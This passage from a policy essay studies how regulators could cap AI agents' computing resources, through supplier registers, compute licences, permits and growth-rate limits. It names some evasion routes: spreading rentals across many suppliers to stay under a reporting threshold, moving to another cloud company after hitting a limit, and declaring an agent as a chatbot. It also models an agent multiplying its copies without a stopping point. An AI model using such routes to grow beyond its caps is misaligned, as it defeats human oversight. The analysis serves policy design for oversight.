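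The paper recommends the scheme only for agents with an identifiable community, reversible harms, verifiable outcomes and work that grows with computing power. Its strongest candidates include agents that allocate power on a city's grid, manage an online cooperative's treasury, share out scientific computers or maintain open-source software. It lists personal assistants, general chatbots, weapons and adversarial trading agents as unsuitable. A freelance agent that makes money for one owner would probably be a poor fit too, because it has no obvious community to vote on it.

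A regulator could keep the licence but replace the vote by issuing each company a budget directly. Whoever held the signing key would then decide how large every agent could become. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the key be held by a regulator, an escrow agent or several representatives acting together.

This hardware is still at the prototype stage, and chips already in use would have no such meter. A controller with 100 licensed chips would also have 100 separate budgets unless the issuer knew that the same controller held them all. Chips can enforce a budget, but someone still has to work out how large it should be for each controller.

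### What suppliers would have to share

To add up a controller's holdings, suppliers need a common identifier, a legal basis for sharing data, and a body to hold the data. US commodity markets have had a version of all three for decades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits the number of contracts a speculator may hold in goods such as wheat or natural gas. Brokers report large positions every day and identify who owns or controls the accounts. The limit generally applies to the combined positions in all accounts that a trader controls or owns at least 10% of, so opening another account doesn't raise it.

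A limit that covers only one market may not restrict a trader's total holdings. In 2006, the New York Mercantile Exchange told Amaranth, a hedge fund, to reduce its positions in natural gas. According to a US Senate investigation the following year, Amaranth did so but increased similar positions on ICE, an electronic exchange where the limits didn't apply. In 2008, Congress gave the CFTC more power over such exchanges. An agent that reaches its limit at one cloud company could similarly move to another, and it would have many more alternatives than Amaranth did.

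Credit bureaus are a less direct comparison. American lenders voluntarily report what each customer owes, and a bureau matches the records by name, date of birth and Social Security number. Lenders take part because a customer with large debts elsewhere may not repay them. A company that rents out GPUs and is paid in advance doesn't face that risk, so it would gain little from learning that a customer also rents elsewhere. Reporting its own customers would also show competitors who its best ones are. So it would probably take a law to make suppliers report.

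Names and company numbers aren't enough as identifiers, because one person can own many companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving each human at most one root credential and tying every agent to a human in a way that lets others see which agents share the same human. Some central authority is hard to avoid because, by a long-standing result of the computer scientist John Douceur that Maleki and colleagues cite, a network without one can't in general stop one party from presenting itself as several.

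Such a credential seems to conflict with the personhood credentials described earlier, which are designed to prevent companies from comparing records. The two could be compatible if the body that kept the totals counted as a single website. Each person would then have one pseudonym with that body, whichever supplier they used, and suppliers could report quantities under it without a name. This would not expose a hired person who lent out their credential. Keeping totals for companies would be harder still, because the body would have to decide whose total a jointly owned company belonged to. In the United States, it could not rely on the Treasury's national ownership database, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

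American banks can share some information about customers with each other, but only when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. A cap on total resources would need data about customers whom nobody suspects of anything. Suppliers would also have to comply with competition law, as noted earlier, and with European privacy law, which requires a lawful reason to process personal data. A statute that required reports above a certain quantity would resolve most of these problems within one country, but it would not oblige foreign suppliers to report.

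The body enforcing the limit would need to know what each customer has, but suppliers wouldn't. A supplier could ask whether a customer may have eight more H100s and receive only a yes or no. The body would have to reserve those eight against the customer's limit before the supplier delivered them, as Zhu and Wang's broker does with money. Otherwise, an agent could order from ten suppliers in the same minute and have every order approved based on the same outdated total.

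Such a database would attract thieves, as credit bureaus do. The 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three large American bureaus, exposed data on about 147 million people. The database would also contain mistakes. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that about 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports that could make them pay more for loans. A similar error in a GPU register could shut down a business that had done nothing wrong, so customers would need to be able to see and correct their records.

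A high reporting threshold would keep most people out of the register but leave some activity uncounted. If suppliers reported only customers with more than four H100s, a controller could rent four from each of 20 suppliers, 80 in total, without appearing in it. Unless the register also covered small rentals by anyone already in it, its totals would be too low.

### The lawful company that passes every check

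Even a complete register would be of little use without a rule about what to do with the totals. Suppose a company with one named owner runs an agent on an open-weight model and tells it to make as much money as possible from design work. The company pays its taxes, delivers good work and never hides that it uses an agent.

The cloud company confirms that the owner's passport is genuine. The bank asks why income is rising, and the owner shows it the invoices. The card network registers the agent, the marketplace verifies the owner's face, and the domain registrar gets a reply to its email. Each has done its job properly, and the KYC checks have established who is paying. But the supplier can't tell from any of these checks whether the agent will ever stop seeking more resources.

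Arbel and colleagues compare KYC with thin identity. They consider thin identity necessary but insufficient, because an agent makes many decisions that no human reviews, and its goals come from training, instructions and memories that nobody fully controls. The owner in this example might be honest about the agent's purpose and still be wrong about what the agent will do to achieve it.

Suppliers could ask what the agent is for, as Egan and Heim suggest for the largest customers. The owner would truthfully answer that it does design work for profit. Thousands of other companies would give the same answer, and most of them also want to earn as much as they can. Open-ended goals like this are normal in business, so suppliers that refused every customer with one would have few customers left.

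An agent can turn extra income into more capacity faster than a human firm, which has to recruit and train people. Arbel and colleagues make a similar comparison with food, which can improve a person's thinking only so much, whereas more computing power lets an agent run more copies of itself, reason for longer and remember more. If each copy earned enough to start another every month, and there was work for all of them, one copy would become 4,096 after a year. If each copy rented one H100 at the median price, their total rent would rise from $2,822 a month to about $11.6 million a month.

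A cap would therefore need a rule that applies at a certain size, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Suppose a law required a permit for any controller with more than 64 H100s, whether rented or owned. An applicant might have to name a person who can stop every copy of the agent, prove it in a drill, state a maximum size and apply again before exceeding it. The stated maximum would limit an agent whose goal has no stopping point. The regulator would need the power to refuse permits, and it would have to publish its reasons for refusing, because otherwise it could easily use permits to punish companies it disliked.

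Limiting the rule to companies that run agents would exempt many others, but a rental company usually can't tell an agent from a chatbot or a weather model by monitoring its GPUs. Customers could declare what they run, with occasional inspections and penalties for lying. But a dishonest company could declare its agent as a chatbot, so the regulator would have to either inspect large users regularly or require them all to have permits.

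At the median price, 64 H100s cost about $181,000 a month, or $2.2 million a year. A $50,000 application would add 2.3% to that annual bill, but only about 0.15% for a company with 1,000 H100s. The burden on legitimate users would be heaviest just above the threshold, where many growing companies and university laboratories might be. Some would stop at 63 H100s to avoid applying.

Waiting for a permit could burden users more than paying for it. A research group that needs 500 GPUs for one week can't wait a month for approval. Regulators could approve trusted users in advance for occasional large jobs, much as the CFTC exempts companies that use futures to protect a real business from price changes. Regulators would need to check each exemption, because an agent's owner could apply for one too. Applicants would also have to reveal expansion plans they would prefer to keep from competitors.

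A limit on the rate of growth would interfere less with companies that are already large. Controllers with more than 64 H100s might need permission only when they grow by more than 20% in a month. An agent that could otherwise double every month would go from 64 H100s to about 570 in a year instead of 262,144. This would give regulators time to notice and intervene, though the agent would keep growing. A new company with a suddenly popular product would have to ask for permission just when it was busiest.

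A cap that covered only rented machines would favour companies with their own data centres. Google and Microsoft could run as many agents as they liked on their own chips, while a smaller competitor would need a permit to run the same number on rented chips. Covering owned machines too would be fairer and close an obvious loophole, but the regulator would then have to track chips after they are sold, including when they are resold or moved across borders, or wait for chips that can enforce a licence themselves.
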